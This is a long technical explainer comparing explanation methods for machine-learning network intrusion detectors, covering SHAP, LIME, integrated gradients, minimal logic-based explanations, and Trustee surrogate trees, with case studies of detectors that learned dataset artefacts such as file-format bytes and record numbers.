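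Before TreeSHAP, a common shortcut was to follow the flow's path down the tree and credit each feature with the change in the expected score at its test. Lundberg and colleagues point out that this uses only one order of the features. The features tested nearest the top get too little credit. If the toy detector were a tree that tested A first, the shortcut would return 0.40 for each feature, but if it tested B first, the shortcut would return 0.60 for A and 0.20 for B.

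Operators also need to know the unit of the scores, so an alert screen that shows only the number isn't enough. XGBoost, the tree-based model in Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani's study, adds up values on a logarithmic scale (log-odds) before converting the total into a probability. The largest SHAP score they report is 8.28, for mean packet size in a flood of connection requests. That is too large to be a difference between probabilities, which never exceeds 1. On the log-odds scale, a score of 1 multiplies the odds of an attack by about 2.7, and a score of 8.28 multiplies them by nearly 4,000.

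### LIME and surrogate trees

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, is older than SHAP and simpler. The software makes many altered copies of the flow, runs the detector on each, gives more weight to the copies that are closest to the original, and fits a simple model, usually a straight-line formula, to the results. The coefficients are the explanation. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

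L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the detector, L measures how badly g reproduces its scores, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is a penalty that keeps g simple.

The choice of π can change the coefficients. Suppose each copy of the toy flow keeps A and B or resets one or both to quiet values. If all copies count equally, the fitted coefficients are 0.50 for A and 0.30 for B, as with SHAP. If copies with one feature reset count far more than copies with both reset, the coefficients approach 0.60 and 0.40, which add up to 1.00 although the total to explain is only 0.80. Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME because its developers chose the weights by rule of thumb, which does not guarantee that the coefficients add up to the total.

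LIME approximates the detector only around a single flow, whereas a global surrogate model approximates it everywhere (Neupane, Ables and colleagues, 2022, *Explainable Intrusion Detection Systems (X-IDS)*, a survey). The surrogate is often a decision tree. Engineers run the detector on a large set of flows and train a small tree to predict its verdicts, ignoring the true labels. Fidelity is the share of flows on which the tree and the detector agree. A tree with 99% fidelity may still disagree with the detector on most attacks if attacks make up less than 1% of the flows, and the two can reach the same verdict in different ways. A path through the tree can also mislead because it may include tests that made no difference to the verdict. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) addresses how to remove these tests. Trustee, a method that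 extracts such trees from network detectors, has been useful mainly for finding flaws in the detectors.

### Integrated gradients

For neural networks there is a method that uses the slope of the model's output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published it in 2017 as integrated gradients. The user picks a baseline input x′, such as a typical quiet flow, and the software moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual flow x. At each step it measures how steeply the score F rises with each feature. A feature's attribution is its average slope along the way, multiplied by how far the feature moved:

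IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x(i) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input goes from the baseline to the flow. Software approximates the integral with a sum over at least a few dozen steps.

A smooth version of the toy detector is F = 0.10 + 0.40a + 0.20b + 0.20ab, where a and b run from 0 (quiet) to 1 (the values in the flood). With the quiet flow as the baseline, the slope for A rises steadily from 0.40 to 0.60 along the path to the flood, so A gets the average, 0.50. The same calculation gives B 0.30. With a busy-hour baseline, the packet rate is the same in the baseline and the flood, so it gets 0. The attributions therefore depend on the choice of baseline, just as SHAP values depend on the choice of background data.

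Shapley values and integrated gradients don't always match. If the last term were 0.20a²b, the detector's scores for the four combinations of quiet and flood values would stay the same, and so would the Shapley values. Integrated gradients would change to about 0.53 for A and 0.27 for B, because they also depend on the detector's scores between those values.

The baseline for integrated gradients needs to be chosen carefully. All zeros is a common choice for images, where it means black, but no real flow has zero duration and zero packets. The method also needs a model with useful gradients. A decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps at a split, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani left integrated gradients out of their comparison for this reason. The method suits autoencoders and other neural detectors.

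### Sets of values that guarantee the verdict

A program can also use logic to explain a verdict, by finding a small set of feature values that is enough to guarantee it, rather than giving every feature a number. Suppose the toy detector raises an alert when the score is above 0.60. Many unanswered requests (A) and a high packet rate (B) together always lead to an alert, whatever the time-to-live. Neither is enough alone, because the score could then be as low as 0.50 or 0.30, so the explanation is A and B together.

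Törnblom, Karlsson and Nadjm-Tehrani (2023), in *Finding Minimum-Cost Explanations for Predictions made by Tree Ensembles*, state the condition precisely. Let c be the input that the model f classified as d. A set E of feature values from c is a valid explanation if

for every possible input x: if x(i) = c(i) for each feature i in E, then f(x) = d

and it is minimal if no smaller part of E meets the same condition. Their tool, VoTE-XAI, finds such a set by deletion:

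1. Fix every feature at the value it had in the flow.
2. Let one feature vary freely over all its possible values.
3. Check whether the verdict stays the same for every input this allows. If it does, leave the feature free. If not, fix it again.
4. Repeat with the next feature until each has had its turn. The features that are still fixed are the explanation.

The third step is the hard one, since nobody can try every possible input. VoTE-XAI instead finds the lowest and highest value each tree could still contribute, then adds up the lows and the highs separately to get a range for the total. If the whole range is on one side of the alert threshold, the verdict is certain. Otherwise, the program splits the inputs according to the tests in one of the trees and examines each part separately.

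Törnblom and colleagues show this on a tiny malware classifier with three trees and six phone permissions, which labels an app as malware when the trees' total is above zero. They check whether an app that requests every permission would still be labeled malware if two of the permissions, installing packages and reading contacts, could each be requested or not. The total could be anywhere from −0.49 to 0.73, and because that range includes zero, it doesn't determine the label. For apps that can install packages, the range narrows to 0.03 to 0.73, so all of them are labeled malware. Among the others, the program finds one that the classifier labels benign, so the explanation can't leave out both permissions.

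This kind of search is extremely slow in the worst case, and *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) notes that the problem is NP-hard for tree ensembles. Törnblom's team still explained more than 3,600 predictions by 50-tree models in 81 seconds, compared with 56 hours for an earlier logic-based tool. Those models had at most 60 features.

An alert can have many minimal explanations, and the order in which the program deletes features determines which one it returns. For a larger malware classifier, deletion produced a set of five permissions, including installing shortcuts and reading device settings. A search for the shortest set found two, sending text messages and keeping the Wi-Fi awake. The sets do not overlap, and either one guarantees the verdict. In another of the team's models, a single prediction had 576,834 minimal explanations. The tool lets users assign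 a weight to each feature, so an operator could make it prefer features that staff can check quickly.

The guarantee holds only for the exact values in the flow, such as 4,812 unanswered requests, though an analyst would read it as covering "many unanswered requests". It also has to hold for every combination of the free features, including impossible ones such as the flow that lasts both 40 minutes and five seconds. An explanation may therefore include a feature only because an impossible flow would get a different verdict if that feature were left free.

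### Questions that the scores leave open

An attribution doesn't identify the cause of the traffic or the intent behind it. Planned maintenance can get the same scores as a session-deletion flood, and a port scan by the operator's own security team can get the same scores as one by an intruder.

An operator cannot tell from the SHAP scores alone how to reverse the verdict, because that depends on the alert threshold, which is not used to calculate them. Lowering the packet rate to a quiet level would reduce the detector's score to 0.50. This would clear the alert at a threshold of 0.60 but not at 0.40, although the SHAP scores are 0.50 and 0.30 in both cases.

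Anyone who wants to know what would reverse the verdict should compute that directly. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021) searches for the smallest change that produces a different verdict, using a measure of size that can reflect how hard each feature is to change. Minimal explanations also help, because any change that reverses the verdict must alter at least one feature in each of them (*Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery*).

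An attribution cannot show whether the verdict is right. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani make this point about VoTE-XAI, whose explanations are proven correct only with respect to the model. If the model misclassifies a flow, the explanation accurately describes a wrong verdict. Negative scores, which mark features that pulled the verdict towards benign, can at least give an analyst a reason to doubt an alert. The researchers left these scores out of their analysis because such features did not help to raise the alert, but an analyst trying to dismiss false alerts quickly may want to see them first.

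### Can a feature that doesn't matter come out on top?

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva argue that even exact Shapley scores can mislead, so better approximations won't help. They call a feature relevant to a verdict if it occurs in at least one minimal explanation, a definition also used in *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024). A feature that occurs in none is irrelevant because it is never needed to guarantee the verdict. They show that, for some models, an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero score, a relevant feature can have a score of zero, or an irrelevant feature can rank above a relevant one.

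The following example shows how the ranking can go wrong. Suppose an engineer wants to know why a detector with an alert threshold of 0.60 raised no alert for a flow. The detector gives any flow with many unanswered requests a score of 0.90, whatever its packet rate. If a flow has few unanswered requests, it scores 0.05 at a low packet rate and 0.35 at a high one. This flow has few unanswered requests and a low packet rate, so it scores 0.05. In the background data, 99% of flows have few unanswered requests and half have a low packet rate, so the expected score is about 0.21.

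When a flow has few unanswered requests, the detector raises no alert, whatever the packet rate. A low packet rate alone doesn't guarantee that verdict, so the packet rate is irrelevant by Huang and Marques-Silva's definition. But its Shapley score is −0.149, while the score for unanswered requests is −0.008. The number of unanswered requests determines the verdict but gets almost no credit, because its value is common among the background flows. The same thing can happen with alerts if nearly all the background flows are attacks.

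SHAP correctly divides the difference between this flow's score and the average score among the features, and most of that difference does come from the packet rate. But analysts act on the verdict, and they can easily mistake a bar chart next to an alert for the reason for the alert.

Another reply is to explain the verdict itself, counting an alert as 1 and no alert as 0. In the example, the packet rate then gets zero and the unanswered requests get −0.01, which ranks them correctly. This does not work in general. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones even in Boolean functions, whose output is already yes or no.

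Relevance is also open to question as a standard for judging attributions. It depends on every possible input, so a single combination of values that never occurs on a real network can make a feature relevant. It also treats a feature that matters in one flow in a million the same as one that matters in half of them, and an analyst with a minute per alert would probably want to know the difference. Shapley scores take frequency into account, which is why they went wrong in the example and also why they are often useful.

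These proofs show that such functions exist, but not that trained detectors resemble them. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the distribution of the affected functions to future research. Testing whether 5G detectors are affected means computing both kinds of explanation for the same alerts and comparing them.

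## Do different methods explain the same alert in the same way?

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani compared TreeSHAP, which gives every feature a score, with VoTE-XAI, which finds a set of feature values that guarantees the verdict. They trained an XGBoost detector on each of three 5G datasets and used both methods to explain 268 correct alerts. Within each dataset, they took the same number of alerts from every attack type, keeping the sample small enough to check each explanation by hand. They measured run times on a separate sample of 3,600 alerts.

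| | 5G-NIDD | MSA | PFCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Floods and port scans | Signalling attacks on 4G and 5G, such as forcing a phone onto a weaker connection | Floods on the link between session management and user plane functions |
| Features | 92 | 478 | 83 |
| Records | 1,215,890 | 25,160 | 7,199 |
| Alerts explained | 88 | 80 | 100 |
| Features with a positive SHAP score | 20–25 | 59–90 | 16–20 |
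| Features in one minimal explanation | 6–15 | 27–41 | 4–6 |
| Mean time for SHAP | 32 ms | 34 ms | 30 ms |
| Mean time for one minimal explanation | 2 ms | 1.7 ms | 1 ms |

On 5G-NIDD, SHAP and VoTE-XAI both put the flow's sequence number, an offset field and the sender's time-to-live near the top, but they differed further down. For one type of port scan, the time-to-live of the returning packets appeared in 97% of VoTE-XAI's minimal explanations and the total number of bytes in about 92%, but SHAP gave both features an average score of zero. Every feature at the top of SHAP's ranking also appeared in VoTE-XAI's explanations.

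### How much of the gap comes from the measurements?

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani conclude that VoTE-XAI's explanations are shorter and more stable. They took their measures of length and run time from *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019), where many such tests originated. That paper proposes six criteria: whether removing the top features lowers the detector's score, whether the explanation is short, whether the method returns something usable for every input, whether repeated runs agree, whether the method is fast, and whether an attacker can manipulate the explanation independently of the verdict.

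The comparison of length favours VoTE-XAI by definition. For SHAP, the researchers counted every feature with a positive score to avoid picking an arbitrary cut-off. In one of the PFCP floods, a feature with an average score of 0.0009 therefore counts as much as one with 0.80. VoTE-XAI's minimal explanations leave out any feature that the verdict doesn't need, so they were always likely to be shorter. Analysts rarely see SHAP's full list, and the tool at Sandia stopped at ten features. A fairer test would fix features in SHAP's order until the verdict was certain, then count them. On the signalling data, even the minimal explanations had at least 27 features, which is far too many for an analyst with a minute per alert.

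The stability measures are even harder to compare. For SHAP, the researchers measured how much each feature's score varied among alerts of the same attack type. For VoTE-XAI, they counted how often each feature appeared across all the minimal explanations. In floods of connection requests, SHAP's score for mean packet size ranged from 1.05 to 8.28, which they treat as unstable. But the score was always positive, so if they had counted appearances for SHAP too, this feature would have been in 100% of the explanations.

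High counts can also hide differences between the explanations an analyst would see. On the PFCP data, minimal explanations have four to six features each, but only the shortest gap between packets appears in nearly all of them. The next most common features appear in about a third. Two equally valid explanations of the same session-deletion flood could therefore share little beyond that gap.

Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, used a stability test that would work for either method. Tolay copied 100 flows from a public dataset of internet-connected devices, shifted nine traffic measurements in the copies by roughly 1% of their usual spread, and kept only copies that had the same verdict and an attack score within 0.05 of the original. The test then compared the top five SHAP features before and after the shift, on a scale where identical lists score 1 and lists that differ in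 one feature score 0.67. The average was 0.78 for an XGBoost detector and 0.89 for a random forest, which also combines many decision trees. So a change that barely affected the detector's output often replaced one of XGBoost's top five features. Nobody has published the same test for VoTE-XAI on 5G data.

Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani also scored only correct alerts, reasoning that operators can only identify and ignore false ones. But identifying false alerts is most of an analyst's work. They did look at all 37 false alerts from 5G-NIDD and found a possible clue. Both methods pointed to the size and shape of the traffic, but VoTE-XAI's explanations lacked the connection-handshake and route features that appeared for real attacks. An analyst might use that to set such alerts aside, but the researchers found the pattern after the fact and did not test it on new alerts.

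They did not examine the false alerts from the signalling data, where the detector wrongly flagged 34 of only 186 benign records (18%, compared with 0.039% on 5G-NIDD). Explaining these alerts would probably have helped an operator more than explaining another set of correct alerts.

### A feature can be essential and still score zero

The choice of measures only partly explains the disagreement over individual features. If a feature appears in every minimal explanation of an alert, some other value of that feature would clear the alert with nothing else changed. Otherwise, the verdict would be certain with that feature free and all the others fixed, so VoTE-XAI could have deleted it first and ended with an explanation that lacks it.

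SHAP can still give the same feature a score near zero, because it gives little credit to a value that nearly all the training flows share. The feature matters to the verdict only because of values the detector almost never receives. This may explain the result for the port scan's returning time-to-live, although a feature that appears in 97% of the pooled explanations may not be essential for every alert.

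Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani argue that VoTE-XAI's choices are also closer to what security experts look for. Their best example is the delay in the handshake that opens a connection, a known sign of scanning. VoTE-XAI included it in 86% to 94% of the explanations for several attack types, while SHAP gave it almost no importance. Other choices are less convincing. A field that marks ping requests appears in 96% of the minimal explanations for HTTP floods, which contain no pings. Its inclusion presumably means that the detector would have reacted differently to a ping, which may be true but would not help an analyst investigate the flood.

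### Run times depend on more than the method

VoTE-XAI takes 1 to 2 milliseconds, which would fit into an xApp's fastest control loop of 10 milliseconds, while SHAP's 30 to 34 milliseconds would not. But Tolay measured SHAP at 3.3 milliseconds for a single flow with an XGBoost detector, and at 0.29 milliseconds per flow in batches of 5,000. Tolay's detector had three times as many trees, although they were shallower. The machines and data also differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a slow result for SHAP may be due more to how the software calls it than to the method itself.

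The choice of detector can make a larger difference to explanation time. SHAP took about 140 milliseconds per flow for Tolay's random forest, 476 times as long as for XGBoost at the same batch size. Tolay estimates that explaining all 3.1 million test flows would take 120 hours for the forest and 15 minutes for XGBoost, though the two detect attacks about equally well.

VoTE-XAI's average explanation time also doesn't show how long the difficult cases take. Logic-based explanation is NP-hard for tree ensembles, so its worst-case running time is not polynomial in the size of the model, although Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani describe it that way. Warnecke and colleagues warn that an attacker may craft inputs that slow an explanation down, so an operator should set a time limit.

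Finding all the minimal explanations of an alert takes much longer than finding one. It took 0.5 to 9 seconds per alert on 5G-NIDD and 0.6 to 1.8 seconds on PFCP, which is acceptable for an investigation. On the signalling data it took about 17 hours on average for a single attack type, so the researchers stopped the search after an hour. Their percentages for that dataset cover only the explanations found by then.

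### Explanations from traffic that cannot exist

In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) worked out what happens to explanations when a method runs the detector on impossible traffic, such as a flow that lasts both 40 minutes and five seconds.

They start by writing down rules for the records. A duration cannot be negative. The largest packet in a flow cannot be smaller than the average one. Flags that exist only in TCP, the protocol that opens connections with a handshake, must be zero in a flow that uses another protocol. If a record stores the range of packet sizes, the range must equal the largest minus the smallest. The records that satisfy every rule form the rule-valid set:

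V = {x : r(x) = 1 for every rule r}

where r(x) = 1 means that record x satisfies rule r.

By their theorem, if two detectors, f and g, give identical outputs for every record in V, an explanation method that runs f only on records in V returns the same explanation for both. The proof follows the method step by step, with the same random choices for both detectors. The method picks its first record before seeing any output, so that record is the same for both. Because the record is in V, the outputs match, and the method picks the same second record. This continues until the method stops, so the two explanations are identical.

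The guarantee fails if the method runs the detector on a record outside V and the detector's output affects the explanation. For example, two detectors might differ only on UDP flows with a TCP connection flag set. No real flow has this combination, so the detectors would always raise the same alerts. But LIME's altered copies of a UDP flood might include such flows, and LIME could then give an operator different explanations for the same alert, ranking the flag highly for one detector and near the bottom for the other.

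Methods that use slopes, such as integrated gradients, need a stronger condition. The slopes must match as well, because two detectors can give the same score for every valid record while their scores change at different rates just outside the valid set. El-Mahmoud and colleagues also extend the theorem to tests of explanations. The usual test of faithfulness replaces important features with zeros or averages, which may produce a record that breaks the rules in the same way.

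The theorem rules out one source of arbitrary differences, but it does not guarantee that an explanation is correct. A program that ignored the detector and always ranked packet size first would satisfy it. The rules are also a minimum standard, because a record can obey all of them and still be unlike anything on a real network, or be impossible for any sequence of packets to produce.

Protocol rules like these could also improve minimal explanations. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the methods that produce such explanations can include constraints from the application and still certify their results. The verdict would then only have to hold for flows that the rules allow, so every existing explanation would remain valid and some could become shorter.

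### What happened when the explainers followed the rules

El-Mahmoud and colleagues built protocol-aware versions of the explanation methods LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which scores features by comparing a neural network's internal activity on the input with its activity on a reference input. They tested these versions with a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost on four public datasets of ordinary computer-network traffic, none from a mobile network.

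Protocol-aware LIME generates altered copies of a record based on the protocols and values in the training data, then repairs any copy that breaks a rule. To measure repeatability, the researchers explained the same record several times and compared the top features. A score of 1.0 means the lists were identical. Standard LIME scored 1.0 in six of the 12 combinations of detector and dataset. In those six, the protocol-aware version averaged 0.575.

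That result covers only half of the combinations, chosen because standard LIME had a perfect score and could not improve. In the other six, repeatability rose every time. The averages over all 12 come from the paper's individual results:

| Datasets | Standard LIME | Protocol-aware LIME |
|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (six combinations) | 1.000 | 0.575 |
| NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS-2017 (six combinations) | 0.313 | 0.583 |
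| All 12 | 0.657 | 0.579 |

The overall drop is modest. More strikingly, standard LIME was either perfect or poor, depending on the dataset, while the new version was mediocre on both. A perfect score may even be a bad sign, because if the detector gives nearly all the altered copies the same output, LIME has nothing to fit and could return the same uninformative list each time. Nobody has checked whether that happened here.

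The faithfulness results are also hard to interpret. The researchers replaced the top features with average values and measured whether larger attributions went with larger drops in the detector's score. The correlation changed sign in five of the 12 combinations, including all four with the neural network. For that network, LIME's average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07, which makes the protocol-aware version look worse. But the replacement values can also break the protocol rules, so the problem may be the test rather than the explanation.

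El-Mahmoud and colleagues changed LIME's sampling and added the repair step at the same time, so their results cannot separate the two effects. They also did not record how often the standard methods produced invalid records, although their theory is about that rate. Their protocol-aware versions of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT mainly use a different reference input, and the researchers do not claim that every record these versions use is valid. Their changes also slowed LIME from about 0.1 seconds per explanation to 1.7, which is too slow for an xApp but acceptable for an engineer checking a detector before deployment.

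The methods agreed only weakly. For each dataset, the researchers compared 66 pairs of configurations, each of which combined a detector with an explanation method. The average correlation between the feature rankings was 0.26 to 0.31, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Some of this disagreement may come from the detectors relying on different features. But when the researchers applied LIME and SHAP to the same neural network on one dataset, the correlation was still only −0.14.

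The protocol-aware configurations agreed more with one another (0.37 on average) than the standard ones did (0.22). On three of the four datasets, protocol-aware integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a correlation above 0.9 with each other. Both use the same neural network and the same rule for choosing a reference input, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

### Which method comes out best depends on the study

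*Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) compared the four methods on alerts from a real security centre at Tallinn University of Technology in Estonia. Suricata, a signature-based detection system, generated the alerts over 60 days in early 2022. The learned model sorted groups of these alerts into important and irrelevant ones, using labels from human analysts, and did not look for attacks in the traffic itself.

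Kalakoti and colleagues used a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network designed for sequences. They trained and tested it on 20,000 alert groups, half of them important, and it classified 99.6% of the 4,000 test cases correctly. In a real queue, a far smaller share of alerts is important, so the model could perform quite differently there.

They then explained 2,000 test cases and scored the explanations with several measures:

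- For faithfulness, they replaced random groups of features with baseline values and measured how well the attributions predicted the change in the model's output.
- For sensitivity, they took the largest change in an explanation among very similar inputs. Lower is better.
- For complexity, they measured how widely the attributions were spread over the features. Lower is better here too.
- For agreement with analysts, they asked the centre's staff to name the five features that matter most, and counted how many were among each method's top five.

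The analysts chose five features: how often the signature fires per day, the signature's identifier, how common that identifier is among similar alerts, how similar the alert group is overall to others, and whether a clustering program had marked the group as unusual.

| Method | Faithfulness | Sensitivity | Complexity | Analysts' features in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.76 | 0.0008 | 2.26 | 3.4 |
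| LIME | 0.42 | 0.36 | 3.03 | 2.6 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.02 | 2.47 | 2.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.18 | 2.17 | 1.7 |

DeepLIFT did best on every measure except complexity, where integrated gradients narrowly beat it. Five features picked at random from the roughly 40 inputs would include fewer than one of the analysts' features on average, and all four methods did better than that.

A second measure of agreement with analysts, the share of total attribution assigned to the analysts' five features, is unusable. A share should lie between 0 and 1, but for DeepLIFT this one has a mean of 0.78 and a standard deviation of 25. Positive and negative attributions probably cancel in the total, and dividing by a total close to zero produces very large values.

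Kalakoti and colleagues suggest DeepLIFT as a preferred method for this kind of model, but other studies of neural networks rank the methods differently. The table lists the methods that appear in at least two of the studies.

| Study | Task | Replacement for removed features | Faithfulness ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | Finding malware and software vulnerabilities | Zeros or neutral equivalents | Integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP |
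| El-Mahmoud and colleagues (standard versions) | Detecting intrusions | Averages | SHAP, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME |
| Kalakoti and colleagues | Sorting Suricata's alerts | A baseline value | DeepLIFT, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients |

Integrated gradients ranks first, second and last across the studies in the table, and SHAP ranks last, first and third. The studies use different data, models, replacement values and exact formulas, so the table cannot show which difference causes the rankings to differ. An operator should therefore test the methods on its own detector instead of choosing the winner of a published comparison.

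The oldest of these studies, by Warnecke and colleagues, had already found that methods often disagree about the same prediction. For the neural network that looks for software vulnerabilities, they report that all six methods picked different top-ten features. When they ran each method several times on the same input, the three that rely on random sampling, including LIME and SHAP, each kept fewer than half of their top features from one run to the next. Integrated gradients involves no random choices, so it gave the same answer every time, as TreeSHAP would.

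### What an operator can test without knowing the true reason

An operator can measure an explanation's speed, length, stability and validity under the protocol, and how often a method returns nothing useful, without knowing why an alert fired. In one of Warnecke's examples, SHAP gave every feature of a harmless phone app a score of zero, because the altered copies it tested almost never changed the classifier's verdict. These tests can rule out bad methods but cannot identify a good one, because a program that always ranks packet size first would score perfectly on speed, length and stability.

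Researchers can also test, at least in part, whether explanations resist tampering. El-Mahmoud and colleagues altered records so that the neural network would misclassify them, repaired the rule violations, and compared the attributions before and after. SHAP's attributions stayed fairly similar under the smallest alterations (0.70, where 1 means the same direction), but similarity fell to 0.04 under the largest. For protocol-aware DeepLIFT, it fell from 0.81 to 0.27. These attacks aimed to change the verdict. The researchers did not test attacks that let the alert fire but make its explanation misleading.

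Faithfulness is harder to test, although it concerns only how the detector reached its verdict, not what caused the traffic. For a minimal explanation, a program can prove that the listed values guarantee the verdict. For attributions, the usual test removes features, and its result depends on what replaces them. An operator could avoid this dependence by building a detector whose reasons are known, such as the two-test decision tree for session-deletion floods, and checking which methods identify both of the tree's tests. A method that misses either one is not worth using, but a method that finds both could still fail on a model with hundreds of trees.

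Engineers can also check confidence scores against confirmed alerts, and suggested responses against replayed attacks, without knowing the reason behind each alert.

Testing the software alone cannot show whether an explanation identifies the right evidence. That requires an independent account of the evidence. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared explanations with expert lists of six to eight features that they had defined in advance for each attack. Across seven attacks, the best configuration for each placed only 40% to 63% of the listed features in its top 15.

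A low score of this kind can mean either that the explanation method misdescribed the model or that the model ignores the features analysts use. If DeepLIFT had missed all five features that the Tallinn analysts chose, it would be impossible to tell from the score alone whether to change the explanation method or the model.

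## Can an explanation show that a detector learned the wrong thing?

An engineer who suspects a detector learned the wrong thing has to find out which features it relies on, work out what that would mean on a real network, and then change those features to see whether the verdicts change. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built Trustee to help with the first step. They applied it to seven published systems with public code and data and found signs of trouble in all of them. They warn that these systems are not a representative sample of the field, because most researchers don't release enough for others to repeat their work.

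### How Trustee imitates a detector

Trustee needs a way to send records to the detector and read its verdicts, and a set of records to send, preferably the training data. From these it builds a surrogate decision tree:

1. Run the detector on every record and store its verdicts.
2. Draw a random sample (30% of the records is the suggested starting point), train a decision tree on part of it and test the tree on the rest.
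3. Find the test records on which the tree and the detector disagree, and add extra copies of them to the pool, so that later trees see more of the difficult cases.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 50 times and keep the tree with the highest fidelity.
5. Prune this tree to its k largest branches, which are the paths that handle the most records. The suggested k is 10.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about ten times and output the tree that agrees most often with the others.

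Jacobs and colleagues measure fidelity with the F1 score instead of the share of matching verdicts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alerts that are real) and recall (the share of attacks that raise an alert), and they calculate it by treating the detector's verdicts as the truth.

Pruning makes the tree readable. One unpruned tree had 899 nodes, and keeping only its three largest branches left a diagram that fits in a corner of a page. However, nearly all records in live traffic are benign, so the largest branches might all end in "benign", and pruning would then remove the rules behind the alerts. Engineers therefore need to balance the records first, as Jacobs's team did for that detector. The last step guards against an unlucky sample. When the researchers skipped it and built 50 trees, most agreed well with one another, but a few matched the rest on only about 80% of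 records.

Trustee also produces a trust report, which presents the tree and statistics about it to support three checks. If a few features determine nearly every verdict, the detector may have learned a shortcut, though the problem may also just be easy. If engineers remove the top feature and retrain without losing accuracy, other fields probably contain the same accidental information. If the values of the main features look unlike those on a real network, the detector may fail there. Someone who knows the protocols has to judge all three.

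### A VPN detector that relied on the file format

One of the seven systems was a neural network that distinguishes VPN traffic (sent through an encrypted tunnel) from other traffic, using the first 784 bytes of each recorded session. Its developers had reported precision and recall of about 100%, and Jacobs's team obtained an average F1 of 0.955 when reproducing the system.

Trustee's tree matched the network on every test record using three checks, on bytes 43, 47 and 49. The researchers then looked up what these bytes contain. The recordings of ordinary traffic include an Ethernet header, but about 90% of the VPN recordings don't. In most VPN recordings, byte 49 is therefore the number of the transport protocol, which is 6 or 17. In recordings with the header, it is part of the sender's hardware address and usually higher. The tree's first check is whether byte 49 is at most 17, which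 has nothing to do with VPNs.

To check this, the researchers altered the suspicious bytes and ran the original network again:

| Bytes altered | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

In the second row, changing those three bytes made no difference, although according to the tree it should have made the network misclassify all the VPN traffic. The tree had perfect fidelity on the test records but didn't describe how the network reached its verdicts, because the network could use other bytes instead. In slides for a talk about this work, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2023) point to one of them, byte 23, which records the link type (1 with an Ethernet header, 101 without).

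The network fails only when the first 128 of its 784 input bytes are scrambled. Part of the failure may occur because scrambling creates byte patterns that were absent from the training data. But the network evidently relied little on the other 656 bytes, where most of the traffic's content would be.

### Heartbleed, and attacks that look too much alike

Heartbleed is a flaw in some encryption software. An attacker sends a short message but states a much longer length, and the server fills out its reply with data from its memory. Detectors trained on CIC-IDS-2017, a public dataset of simulated office traffic, identify the attack with near-perfect scores, although the usual test portion contains as few as three Heartbleed flows.

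For a random forest trained on this data, Trustee's tree caught every Heartbleed flow by checking whether the server's largest packet exceeded about 12,000 bytes. That is sensible, since the attack makes the server send too much data. Jacobs and colleagues then removed this feature and found that the total time between the server's packets separated the attacks almost as well. In the raw recordings, the attacker had never closed the connection between messages, so that total was huge.

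The researchers generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool but closed the connection after each reply. The random forest missed all 1,000. The new flows still contained very large packets, so the pruned tree's first rule would have caught them. As with the VPN network, the tree helped the researchers find the problem but did not predict how the detector would behave.

A third system looked at individual bits of packet headers and scored 0.999 on the same dataset. Its tree began with the time-to-live counter. In this dataset the attackers were outside the network and the ordinary users inside it, and most attacks came from one machine whose operating system starts the counter at 64. The researchers deleted that field and other prominent ones until a single group of header bits remained, and the retrained model still scored 0.990. On 12 hours of traffic from a university campus, the original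 model's average F1 was 0.282, and it recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service flows. (The labels came from Suricata's signatures, so they are not perfect either.)

The fourth case is Kitsune, a set of autoencoders that flags unusual traffic. It was tested on Mirai, malware that takes over cameras and similar devices. Trustee's tree showed that Kitsune's anomaly score depended mainly on the number of packets per time window. In the test recording, the attack produced about six times as many packets per second as normal traffic. When Jacobs's team spread the attack packets out over time, the score fell into the range of harmless traffic. High packet volume is a real sign of this attack, but the recording exaggerated it.

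### A 5G detector that may rely on record numbers

Someone found the VPN flaw by looking up what byte 49 was. The features "Seq" and "Offset" in 5G-NIDD, the largest dataset in the 2025 comparison of SHAP and VoTE-XAI, also need to be looked up.

Samarakoon, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2022) recorded this traffic for *5G-NIDD* on a 5G test network in Oulu, Finland. Phones generated the benign traffic while small computers attacked a server. The researchers captured each attack in its own session at two base stations, then used Argus to convert the packets into flow records. They labelled the flows and merged the files.

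So Argus produced the two fields. Debian's *ra(1)*, the manual page for the program that reads Argus records, defines "seq" as the "argus sequence number" and "offset" as the "record byte offset in file or stream". By these definitions, the fields give a record's number and its position in a file or stream, and neither describes the traffic.

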